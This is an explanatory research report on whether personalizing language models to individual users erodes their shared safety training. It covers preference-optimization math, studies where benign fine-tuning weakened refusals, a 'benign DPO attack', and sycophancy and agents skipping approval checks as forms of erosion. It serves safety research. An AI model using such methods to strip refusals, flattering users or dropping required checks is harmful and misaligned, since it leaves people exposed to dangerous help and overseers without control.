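# Does optimizing AI models for individual users erode their shared safety training?

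## What is the shared safety layer, and how is a model adapted to one user?

Companies such as OpenAI and Meta train large language models and offer the same models to all their users. Part of the training teaches a model to answer honestly and to decline requests that would help someone cause harm. The shared safety layer is the resulting behavior, before anyone adapts the model to a particular person. A chatbot may adapt, for example, by remembering that a user is vegetarian or picking up the tone they like. Researchers have gone further and trained separate weights or scoring models for single users. A personalized version is the model with all of one user's adaptations in place.

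Safety training and personalization use much the same methods. Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on judgments about which of two answers is better. Fitting a model to one person often means taking the model that already refuses and training it again on that person's judgments. The second round can therefore undo some of the first, and the mathematics shows fairly precisely when this can happen.

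### Learning from preference pairs

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. They then have it write two answers to the same prompt and ask a person to pick the better one. Each choice produces a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, a winning answer y_w and a losing answer y_l. In the last stage, they train the policy, the model that writes the answers, to produce more answers like the ones people picked.

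The last stage needs a number for every answer, including answers that nobody has judged. A reward model supplies it. This is a second network, often a copy of the language model with an extra output layer, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score r(x,y). The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, connects scores to choices:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))]

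Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by three points wins 95% of the time. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so they stay the same if every answer to a prompt gains ten points. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and a 4 from one person's reward model may not mean the same as a 4 from another's.

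Training the policy simply to maximize the score works badly, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was fitted on. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from a reference model π_ref:

maximize E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that the reference model would rarely give. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is reliable and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

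This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive and which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) restates. For personalization, take the reference to be the safety-trained model, π_0, and the reward to be one user's reward, r_u. The best policy for that user is then

π_u(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) · exp(r_u(x,y)/β)

The formula multiplies the safety-trained model's probability of giving an answer by a factor that depends on how much the user likes that answer. The ∝ sign means the formula leaves out a constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one.

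Suppose that π_0 refuses a certain harmful request 999 times in 1,000 and complies once, and that a user's reward model scores the harmful answer three points above the refusal. With β = 1, the odds of compliance rise by a factor of e³, about 20, and the personalized version complies about 2% of the time. With β = 0.5, the factor is e⁶, about 400, and compliance reaches 29%. With β = 0.25, it passes 99%. In each case the safety training is still in the formula as π_0, but the user's reward counteracts it. A large enough reward can make any harmful answer likely, because a language model gives every possible string of text some probability above zero.

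The same formula also implies that if the user's reward scores the refusal and the harmful answer equally, a perfectly trained policy keeps the odds between them exactly where the safety training put them. Real training differs in an important way, because the formula treats every prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all prompts. An update learned from harmless requests can therefore change the answers to harmful ones.

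Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward, which gives r = β·log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers to one prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimize directly on the preference pairs, here with π_0 as the reference:

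L = −E[ log σ( β·log(π(y_w|x)/π_0(y_w|x)) − β·log(π(y_l|x)/π_0(y_l|x)) ) ]

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each training step makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, and the step is larger for pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly. DPO has no separate penalty term. The restraint comes from the ratios to the reference model, and the loss evaluates those ratios only on answers in the preference data. If one user's pairs are all about recipes and emails, no term in the loss registers a change in how the model answers a request for malware.

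### What harmlessness and honesty training add

Training for harmlessness uses the same method with different data. The prompts include requests for dangerous help, and the preferred answer is a refusal or a safe alternative. Human judgments of this kind are expensive, and Rafailov and colleagues note that developers also have a language model produce the preference data for harmlessness, while people supply only a written rubric.

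Honesty poses a different problem, because people do not always prefer the honest answer. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A good model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers. Internet text teaches the model that the belief is common, and raters who share the belief may prefer answers that confirm it. Honesty training must still supply judgments that favor the correct answer, and training on a single user's approval can push the model away from it.

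### Safeguards outside the weights

A deployed chatbot has other parts besides its policy. The provider puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before each conversation. Separate classifiers, which are smaller models with their own weights, can scan requests and answers and block some of them. Agents, which act on a user's behalf, also have checks on their actions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists "a separate check before dots act" among the safeguards for the company's personal agents.

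Other safeguards work at the account level. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that developers send a hashed identifier for each end user with their requests. Willing (2026), in *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*, reports on a system that lets OpenAI monitor for risky activity even when a business customer has arranged for OpenAI to keep none of its data.

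Personalization affects these safeguards unequally. A system prompt works only as far as the policy follows it, so an update that changes how the policy treats instructions can weaken the prompt's effect. Retraining the policy doesn't change a classifier with its own weights, but the retrained policy may produce kinds of output that the classifier was never tested on. A product can therefore remain fairly safe even when the model inside it has lost some of its refusals. Most experiments on personalization test the bare model, so they measure the shared safety layer but can overstate the danger to someone using the finished product.

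### Four ways to fit a model to one person

*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing personalization methods into three families: personal reward models, personal weights, and personal information in the prompt. A fourth family steers the model while it generates text.

Developers fit a **per-user reward model**, r_u, to one person's choices and then train a policy against it. A company can collect many comparisons from its users as a whole, but a single person supplies few, and Jin and colleagues observe that explicit preference labels are rare for open-ended writing. Researchers therefore often construct the pairs. They may treat the user's own text as the winner and a very different user's answer to the same prompt as the loser, or sample several answers and use the model's own probabilities to pick the best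 and the worst. Jin and colleagues argue that such pairs can improve the training loss while the writing fits the user less well, which they call personalization divergence. They propose choosing pairs by an outside measure of fit, such as ROUGE or BLEU, which count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text. These scores can capture a person's style, but they don't measure whether an answer is harmful.

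A **per-user adapter** is a small set of added weights that developers train for one user while the main model stays frozen. The most common kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. For a W with 4,096 rows and columns, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-8 adapter needs only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. That makes it feasible to store one per user, though Jin and colleagues still count storage as a drawback, along with overfitting when the user has provided little data. An adapter's small size doesn't limit how far it can change the model's behavior.

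**Steering at decoding time** leaves the weights of π_0 unchanged and applies the user's preferences while the model generates an answer. In the simplest form, best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and a personal reward model picks one. The reward model can only pick from what π_0 produces, so if π_0 gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, best-of-16 sampling will give one at most about 1.6% of the time, however much the user's reward favors it. A more aggressive form adjusts the probability of each next word according to a personal score, which imitates the formula for π_u step by step. This form has no such cap, and a strong enough adjustment can override a refusal.

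In **context personalization**, the provider adds information about the user to the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Personalization Meets Safety*, a survey by Luo, Han and colleagues (2026), expresses this as y = LLM(x, U, M), where x is the request, U is a compact description of the user, and M is a memory built from past conversations. U can be a table of attributes (age: 30), a paragraph about the person's character and interests, or preferences inferred from clicks and corrections. The method requires few resources and is easy to reverse, since deleting the user information restores the original model. Jin and colleagues note that the prompt has limited room and that the method relies heavily on what users state explicitly. Even though the weights stay the same, the model can answer the same request differently when a profile precedes it.

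These methods can also be combined. Jin and colleagues train the policy's weights and also retrieve similar items from the user's history into the prompt. Luo and colleagues complain that researchers mostly study the methods one at a time, so there is less evidence about combinations.

The differences between the methods limit what any one experiment can establish. A test of a reward model shows which answers it scores highly, but whether a policy trained on those scores would give harmful answers also depends on β, the training data and how strongly π_0 refused to begin with. Results from a fine-tuned model do not carry over to a model with a memory file in its prompt. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives a similar warning about the company's own work, that lessons from earlier models or different training methods are useful but not definitive for later models.

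### What consumer products use in late 2026

Context personalization is widely used. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's written instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. It looks for relevant material only when that is likely to improve an answer. OpenAI's *Silnější základ pro paměť ChatGPT* (2026), the Czech version of a June announcement, introduced a new system for condensing this material and said that hundreds of millions of people have memory. According to the announcement, good memory carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and constraints, and stays current. These criteria concern how well the memory serves the user, and a memory could meet all of them while making the model more inclined to flatter.

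Similarly, Meta says on its help pages that Meta AI can remember details such as a food the user likes and use it more often in recipes. It says the assistant also draws on age, gender and interests inferred from activity across Meta's products, including the ads a person interacts with. The user may therefore never have stated much of this information.

Personal agents, such as the Muse agent Meta launched in September 2026, are newer. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that remembers what matters to a person and acts on details mentioned only once, such as friends' dietary restrictions when it sends invitations. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users can also change how it communicates.

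OpenAI introduced its own agents, called Dots, in the same month. They work around the clock on their own cloud computers. In the Japanese version of the launch post, *dots のご紹介* (2026), OpenAI promises that a Dot learns continuously from feedback and comes to know the user's preferences, way of thinking and standards for good work. Either stored notes or a personal adapter could produce that kind of learning. Sood (2026), in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*, reports that Dots now choose among several shared models for each task, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra. This is some evidence for notes, because they carry over from one model to the next, while an adapter fits only the model it was trained on and each user would need a separate one for every model.

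Context personalization is thus the only one of the four methods that the companies' statements confirm for these products. Experiments on the other three (per-user reward models, adapters and decoding) are evidence of what providers could build. Individual users can also affect the weights, but more slowly. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on. This changes the shared model for all users at once, so it is not per-user preference optimization, but it does let users' reactions shape the safety layer.

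### What counts as erosion

Erosion can mean any of three losses. Measuring each one requires comparing the model's results on the same tests with and without personalization.

The first loss is an increase in harmful answers. The usual measure is the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. Counting refusals would be misleading, because a model that stops refusing harmless questions has improved. Luo and colleagues point out that guidance on medication doses may be fine for one person and dangerous for another, so a personalized model can do harm with an answer that would pass a fixed, standard test.

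A loss of honesty shows up mostly as sycophancy, where the model agrees with or praises a user when it should correct them or express doubt. Researchers can measure this by asking questions with known answers, with and without a hint of what the user believes, and counting how often the model abandons a correct answer when given the hint. Mistakes the model makes regardless of who is asking do not count as erosion.

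The third loss is that agents make fewer checks before risky actions. Current products have such checks. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot that notices a price drop will start a refund request only once the user approves. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that US subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. Muse also asks the user when it needs approval, according to Fast Company Middle East. A natural measure of this loss is the share of risky actions that an agent takes without a required check. Only required checks count because users may legitimately relax others, for example through the Custom Rules that OpenAI lets them set for their Dots. A check skipped under such a rule is therefore not a loss, unlike one skipped because the agent inferred from a month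 of quick approvals that it could stop asking.

For all three losses, an average over users can hide the cases that matter most. If the rate of harmful responses rises by one percentage point, every user's version may have become slightly worse, or one version in a hundred may have lost its refusals completely while the rest are unchanged. In the second case, a few people have a model that will help with nearly anything.

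Even a rare failure of personalization could affect many people and be hard to detect. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company reaches 1.2 billion people a week. If personalization went badly wrong for one user in 1,000, that would be 1.2 million people. If each of their versions answered half of all harmful requests and everyone else's answered none, the average rate would be 0.05%, which most benchmarks could not distinguish from zero. An experiment with 100 randomly chosen users would have about a 90% chance of including no affected users.

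## How can training on harmless preferences weaken refusals?

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) took OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, two chat models that refused nearly all harmful requests, and trained them further on ordinary data. The data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and, for Llama only, from LLaVA-Instruct, a collection of instructions about images. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

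After one pass of training on Alpaca, the harmful-response rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly raised it slightly less, from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama. LLaVA-Instruct raised Llama's rate from 0% to 18.8%. Refusals were consistently weaker in some categories, including malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless examples pass toxicity filters, so screening the training data offers little protection.

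A short calculation shows how such data can affect refusals at all. Let s(h) be the log-odds that a model complies with a harmful request h, and let g_h be the direction in which a change to the weights would raise s(h) fastest. A training step on a harmless example moves the weights a small distance η in a direction of its own, g_b. To a first approximation, the step changes the log-odds by

Δs(h) ≈ η · (g_h · g_b)

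The change is zero only if the two directions are at right angles, and nothing in ordinary training keeps them that way. The step weakens the refusal if their dot product is positive and strengthens it if the product is negative. Many weakening steps add up, and it is not obvious why the product is so often positive.

### Results on newer models

The effect has persisted in newer models. In the largest replication, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. They used three collections of instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca) and two sets of narrower tasks, GSM8K's math word problems and MedQA's medical questions. Most versions used a LoRA adapter trained for 200 steps on 1,600 examples. For two models, the researchers also trained all the weights,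 using only the instruction data. They counted refusals as weakened when a version's harmful-response rate was at least ten percentage points above the original model's, which was true of 84 of the 138 versions.

| Model and training | Rate before | Versions with weakened refusals | Rate in those versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, adapter | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34–59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 0.7% | 9 of 9 | 54–84% |
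| Qwen3-8B, adapter | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23–34% |
| Qwen3-8B, all weights | 3.1% | 9 of 9 | 41–71% |
| Ministral-8B, adapter | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46–92% |
| Gemma-3-12B, adapter | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18–24% |
| OLMo-2-13B, adapter | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 12–48% |
| Qwen3-14B, adapter | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13–36% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, adapter | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 11–22% |
| Qwen3-32B, adapter | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13–22% |

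The type of data mattered greatly. Among the seven models other than Qwen3-30B-A3B, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 adapter versions, Dolly in 18 of 21 and Code-Alpaca in 15 of 21. The medical questions never did, and the math problems did only in OLMo-2-13B. When asked how to rob a bank, Llama-3.1-8B still declined after training on math problems but began a plan after the same amount of training on Alpaca. A likely reason is that Alpaca's requests ("provide a list", "explain how") have the same form as many harmful requests, while word problems do not. The math result fits poorly with an earlier study, summarized in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which found that lists, bullet points and mathematical formats tended to do the most harm.

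It is hard to say whether the effect has grown or shrunk since 2023, because Cao and colleagues' 34–59% for Llama-3.1 is not directly comparable with the 16% for Llama-2. They count any compliance as harmful, use different test requests and train with different settings. Still, there is no sign of a general improvement. Within the Qwen3 family, refusals weakened less in the 32-billion-parameter model than in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter ones. Larger models may be less affected, but Cao and colleagues tested nothing above 32 billion parameters.

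In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report even larger losses from much less data. They trained all the weights of two models on 100 Alpaca examples, repeated five times. The harmful-response rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. The training also damaged Llama more broadly, lowering its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 69% to 55%. Qwen's score fell only from 74% to 70%, so its damage was much more specific to refusals.

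### Refusals that depend on the first few words

One explanation is that refusals depend largely on the stock phrases that open them. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of their harmful test requests. They then began each of the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, although the base model had no safety training. It had already learned from ordinary text that an apology leads to a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making the apology likely.

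The researchers compared the safety-trained and base models token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and found that they differed mostly in the first few tokens of an answer. Once a safety-trained model has begun a harmful answer, it will often continue.

This makes it easy to weaken refusals by accident. Answers in a dataset like Alpaca go straight to the content, and each one trains the model to open that way. If the model also opens that way when it answers a harmful request, little in the rest of the answer stops it from complying. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes the first few tokens most, but they trained on harmful examples in that experiment.

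For harmless data, the best evidence comes from Cao and colleagues. For each original model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. But at the last position before the answer, where the model computes the answer's first token, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the other versions.

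So the models still represented harmful requests as harmful but were less likely to refuse them. That counts against simple forgetting, which Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 as a possible cause. The evidence is not conclusive. On requests from sources new to the probe, versions with weakened refusals kept only 84% of the separation at the end of the request. A probe also can't show whether the model uses the information it detects in the activations.

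Guo and colleagues found that damaged refusals are easy to restore, which also suggests that the knowledge survives. After training on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought the harmful-response rate back to 0%. Without any retraining, starting the answer with a refusal phrase cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in a Llama model that they had given extensive extra safety training. In a model with less extra safety training, the same phrase cut the rate only from 85.7% to 34.9%, so the opening words explain only part of the damage. Refusal also need not depend so heavily on the opening words, since the staged training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between tokens 20 and 100 of an answer.

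### Overlap between safety and ordinary learning

If safety occupied its own set of directions in the weights, developers could keep later updates out of those directions, and harmless training would be less of a problem. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They identified the directions in which alignment training had moved the weights most, then fine-tuned the models and kept only the part of each update along those directions.

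These directions mattered for both useful and harmful updates, which suggests they aren't specific to safety. An update learned from math problems improved math scores more when confined to these directions than when confined to random ones, and an update learned from harmful examples did more harm. When the researchers trained on a mixture of math and harmful examples and then removed these directions from the resulting update, both harmfulness and math ability fell. Safety training and later training both seem to use the directions in which the model learns most effectively. The experiments cover only linear subspaces, so safety might still be separable in a more complicated way.

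Several researchers have blamed weakened refusals on the harmless examples that overlap most with harmful training. To test this, Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful data. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 least similar examples still raised the harmful-response rate to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. Removing the most similar examples would therefore reduce the damage but leave most of it.

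Even an update that starts at right angles to the safety-relevant directions may later turn toward them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a theory in which the curvature of the training loss gradually bends the path of the weights that way. In this theory, the damage to alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training does 16 times the damage. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to weaken refusals much earlier. In the runs by Cao and colleagues that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance rose by a median of 22 points, and 9 of those points had appeared after 25 of the 200 steps, when a fourth-power law would predict almost no change. The theory probably matters more for updates that developers deliberately steer away from safety-relevant directions, since those might look safe early on and fail later.

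### Compliance that spreads from harmless requests

Safety-trained models also refuse some requests they should answer. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace this in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* to the harmful requests in the safety data, which contain harmless phrases as well as harmful ones. A model can learn to refuse in response to either, so it might refuse to explain how to kill a stalled computer program because of the word "kill".

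If a model relies on the same cues to refuse harmless and harmful requests, training it to answer the harmless ones can weaken its refusals of the harmful ones. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained to answer harmless requests it had tended to refuse can also become more willing to answer harmful ones. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to prefer helpful answers over refusals on harmless requests can have the same effect, in both commercial and open models and with both adapters and full training.

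This explanation bears most directly on personalization. It is reasonable for a user to rate a needless refusal poorly, and for the provider to want the model to learn from that rating. The rating is correct for that request, but problems arise when the model generalizes it too far.

The effects of training on a narrow subject can spread even further. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025), cited by Cao and colleagues, found that fine-tuning on insecure code made models broadly misaligned. A follow-up by Giordani (2025), cited by Guo and colleagues, attributes the erosion of safety under narrow training to internal dimensions shared by the narrow task and safety. These results show that the subject of the training data is a poor guide to which behaviors will change. Insecure code is harmful training data, though, so the results don't establish that training on a preference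 for short emails would have a similar effect.

### Which weights carry refusal

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) used two pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one had safety training. The researchers copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into the other and counted how many refusals transferred.

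Language models of this kind have two main types of weights. Attention weights move information between positions in the text, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) weights process the information at each position. In one pair of models, Zong and colleagues used 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered. The partner refused 61 of them after all the safety-trained model's MLP weights were copied into it, but only 8 after all the attention weights were copied instead. With the MLP weights, it also refused 33 of 100 harmless requests, which fits the idea that proper and mistaken refusals share a mechanism. Over-refusal was rarer in the other pair, though some of its samples were tiny.

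Within the MLP weights, layers 8 to 11 were the most useful group in both pairs, but copying them alone restored only 13 of the 100 refusals. The groups also interacted, since copying six of the seven produced 64 refusals, slightly more than copying all seven. Refusal is therefore somewhat concentrated, but a provider could not protect it by freezing any single small component.

Guo and colleagues locate the weakness near the end of the network. After training on 100 harmless examples, the sensitivity of refusals to small weight changes had risen about elevenfold in part of the last layer's MLP weights, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. They also replaced the fine-tuned model's final-layer activations with those of the original, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words. This swap is weak evidence for that location, because the final activations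 almost completely determine the next word, so replacing them would restore the refusal wherever the damage had occurred. Cao and colleagues saw their damaged and undamaged versions diverge earlier, between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers.

These findings can all be true because later training can disrupt a behavior in a different part of the model from where safety training stored it. For example, Cao and colleagues' adapters changed only attention weights, not the MLP weights that matter most in Zong and colleagues' transplants, yet 66 of the 120 adapter versions had weakened refusals.

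### How much of the loss comes from training choices?

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that researchers have mistaken the effects of poor training settings for an inherent trade-off. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with standard settings, its harmful-response rate reached 16.0%. With a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps, the rate was 4.6%, and the model scored slightly higher on an instruction-following test. On Alpaca, tuning the settings cut the rate from 18.5% to 8.1%, but the instruction-following score fell slightly.

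Their explanation is that models keep refusing only while their weights stay within a fairly small region around the original values, but remain useful across a larger one. As they added more random noise to the weights, the models stopped refusing well before they stopped being useful. Large, erratic training steps can push the weights out of the smaller region, while smaller, steadier steps can teach the same task and keep the weights inside it.

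Some of the other results support them. Guo and colleagues' drastic figures came from training that also damaged Llama's general knowledge. When they used an adapter with the same 100 examples, Llama kept its general knowledge and its harmful-response rate fell to 2.4%. The choice of data also matters. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on up to 50,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction collection, and measured a harmful-response rate of at most 0.2%.

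Other results show the limits of the argument. Qi and colleagues used the officially recommended settings for Llama-2 and still recorded harmful response rates of 12% to 19%, so developers who follow the recommendations can still weaken a model's refusals. Kim and colleagues' tuning reduced the rate on the same harmful requests from 63.5% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% for Phi-3, which still left substantial safety losses. The tuned models also did worse on complicated but harmless requests, with Llama's score dropping from 80% to 75%, so part of the improvement may come from models being more cautious about everything.

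The number of training steps has a less consistent effect. Qi and colleagues found that extra passes through the data did not necessarily weaken safety further. Kim and colleagues found that extra passes at a low learning rate could even cut the rate, from 15.6% to 8.6%. But with Guo and colleagues' adapters, increasing the training examples from 100 to 5,000 raised Llama's rate from 2.4% to 44.8%, while its general knowledge barely declined.

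Missing safety data may also be a cause, since none of the standard datasets teaches refusal. Qi and colleagues mixed between 250 and 1,000 safety examples into Alpaca, which lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to around 20%, still far above the original 5.5%. Kim and colleagues had more success with Llama-2. A similar mixture lowered its rate from 16.0% to 4.8% on Dolly and from 18.5% to 9.8% on Alpaca. Safety data helps, but the amount needed seems to depend on the model and how it learned to refuse.

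Training choices therefore explain much of the size of the safety loss. With little data, they can sometimes prevent it, but they have not eliminated it across models and datasets. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) derive theoretical limits on how well fine-tuning can preserve safety while adding capability. These limits are compatible with Kim and colleagues' results because an unavoidable trade-off can still be small.

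### How one user's update differs

All of these experiments trained on general datasets or constructed examples, not on the accumulated preferences of a real person. Training on one user's preferences would differ from this in several ways, some of which should make it safer.

The most obvious difference is the amount of data. One person may supply dozens of judgments, while the experiments mostly used thousands of examples. A small dataset lowers the risk but does not remove it. After Guo and colleagues trained adapters on 100 examples, the standard Llama and Qwen models were at 2.4% and 4.5%, both below their starting rates. But two Llama models that the researchers had first given extra safety training rose from 0% to 24.5% and 11.0%.

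Per-user adapters may also have a lower rank than the ones in these experiments. Guo and colleagues used rank 32 and Cao and colleagues used rank 16, while a provider storing millions of adapters might prefer rank 8 or less. Both teams, like Kim and colleagues, found that training adapters did less damage than training all the weights, but Yoon and colleagues found cases where it did more. Guo's and Cao's teams each used only one rank, so it is unclear whether a lower rank would be safer.

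The kind of data may have the opposite effect. Personal preferences mostly concern open-ended writing and advice, which are much closer to Alpaca's data than to math problems. Most of the experiments also trained models to imitate answers, whereas personalization often trains on preference pairs, which can directly train a model not to refuse if the user has rated some refusals poorly.

The least understood difference is that the experiments train a model once, while a provider might update a personal adapter every week. If each update starts again from the shared model and uses all the user's data, the result should resemble one larger training run. If each update continues from last week's weights, small changes can accumulate, including those from data the provider has since deleted. Guo and colleagues' Llama adapter gave harmful answers 44.8% of the time after training on 5,000 judgments,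 a total that a user who gives ten a day would reach in about 16 months.

Safety can also vary between users' models by chance. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same training with a different random seed, the harmful-response rate differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset in their adapter experiments, whether training weakened refusals, by their definition, depended on the seed. A provider that trained a million adapters with the same recipe could therefore expect some to be much less safe than average, even if every user supplied identical data.

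## Does a reward model fitted to one person still penalize harm?

When a provider trains or steers a policy with personal reward models, refusals depend on how those models score answers to harmful requests. Most people, however, will never have compared such answers. The evidence so far suggests that personal reward models still usually score the safe answer higher, but less reliably than the model they started from. The effect on a policy trained on their scores is much less clear.

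### From a score gap to a harmful answer

Let Δ be the amount by which a user's reward model scores a harmful answer above a refusal. By the formula for π_u, the best policy for that user multiplies the safety-trained model's odds of complying by e^(Δ/β). If π_0 complies with probability p, the personalized version complies with probability

p_u = p·e^(Δ/β) / [1 − p + p·e^(Δ/β)]

Suppose π_0 complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, so the odds are 1 to 99. At Δ/β = 2, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4 and compliance reaches about 7%. At Δ/β = 4, the factor is about 55 and compliance reaches about 36%. Compliance passes 50% at Δ/β = 4.6. A negative gap lowers compliance, to 0.14% at Δ/β = −2.

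A fairly weak preference can produce these ratios. The Bradley-Terry model ties Δ to how often the user would pick the harmful answer over the refusal. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) gives β = 0.1 as the default in popular training software. With that β, a ratio of 4 requires Δ = 0.4, which means the user would pick the harmful answer 60% of the time. With β = 1, the same ratio requires Δ = 4, which means the user would pick it 98% of the time.

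Users' dislike of refusals could make Δ positive even if they have no interest in harm. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) provides some evidence from simulated users. The researchers trained models on a reward that predicted user satisfaction, then used regression to find which features of an answer went with a higher score. Plain refusals ("I cannot") and words of caution lowered the reward in every environment. Asking the user questions raised it in two of them, so harm was not the only way to score well. The regression covers only answers that these models wrote, but it shows that a satisfaction score can penalize refusals.

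### The personalization tax

The main measurements of safety in personal reward models come from Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. They compared eight ways of predicting which of two answers a user would choose:

- an existing reward model with no further training
- a pooled model trained on everyone's choices
- an individual model for each user
- a conditional model, which sees the user's ID in the prompt
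- Personalized RM, which learns a common part and a personal part for each user
- variational preference learning, which infers a hidden description of the user from their choices
- group preference optimization, which learns from many users how to predict a new one from a few examples
- retrieval, which shows a language model three of the user's past choices on similar requests

The experiments used LLaMA-2-7B as the base model and three datasets. Reddit TL;DR contains five real annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts. P-SOUPS has six simulated users with opposing preferences for expertise, detail and style. Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models in place of users.

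The datasets differ in how often users disagree. At least one user disagreed with the others on 49% of the TL;DR pairs, 87% of the Personal-LLM pairs and all of the P-SOUPS pairs. On P-SOUPS, Personalized RM predicted 86% of choices correctly, while the pooled model did no better than chance. On TL;DR, Personalized RM scored 68% and the pooled model 64%.

To measure what a reward model loses through this better fit, Dong and colleagues took one already trained for safety and reasoning and fitted it to the users. They then tested it on RewardBench, where the score is the share of answer pairs in which the model correctly picks the answer known to be better. They call a drop in score the personalization tax.

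| Reward model | Users' choices | Safety | Reasoning | Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fitting | 51–65% | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| TL;DR, individual | 65% | 93% | 84% | 97% |
| TL;DR, pooled | 63% | 87% | 83% | 95% |
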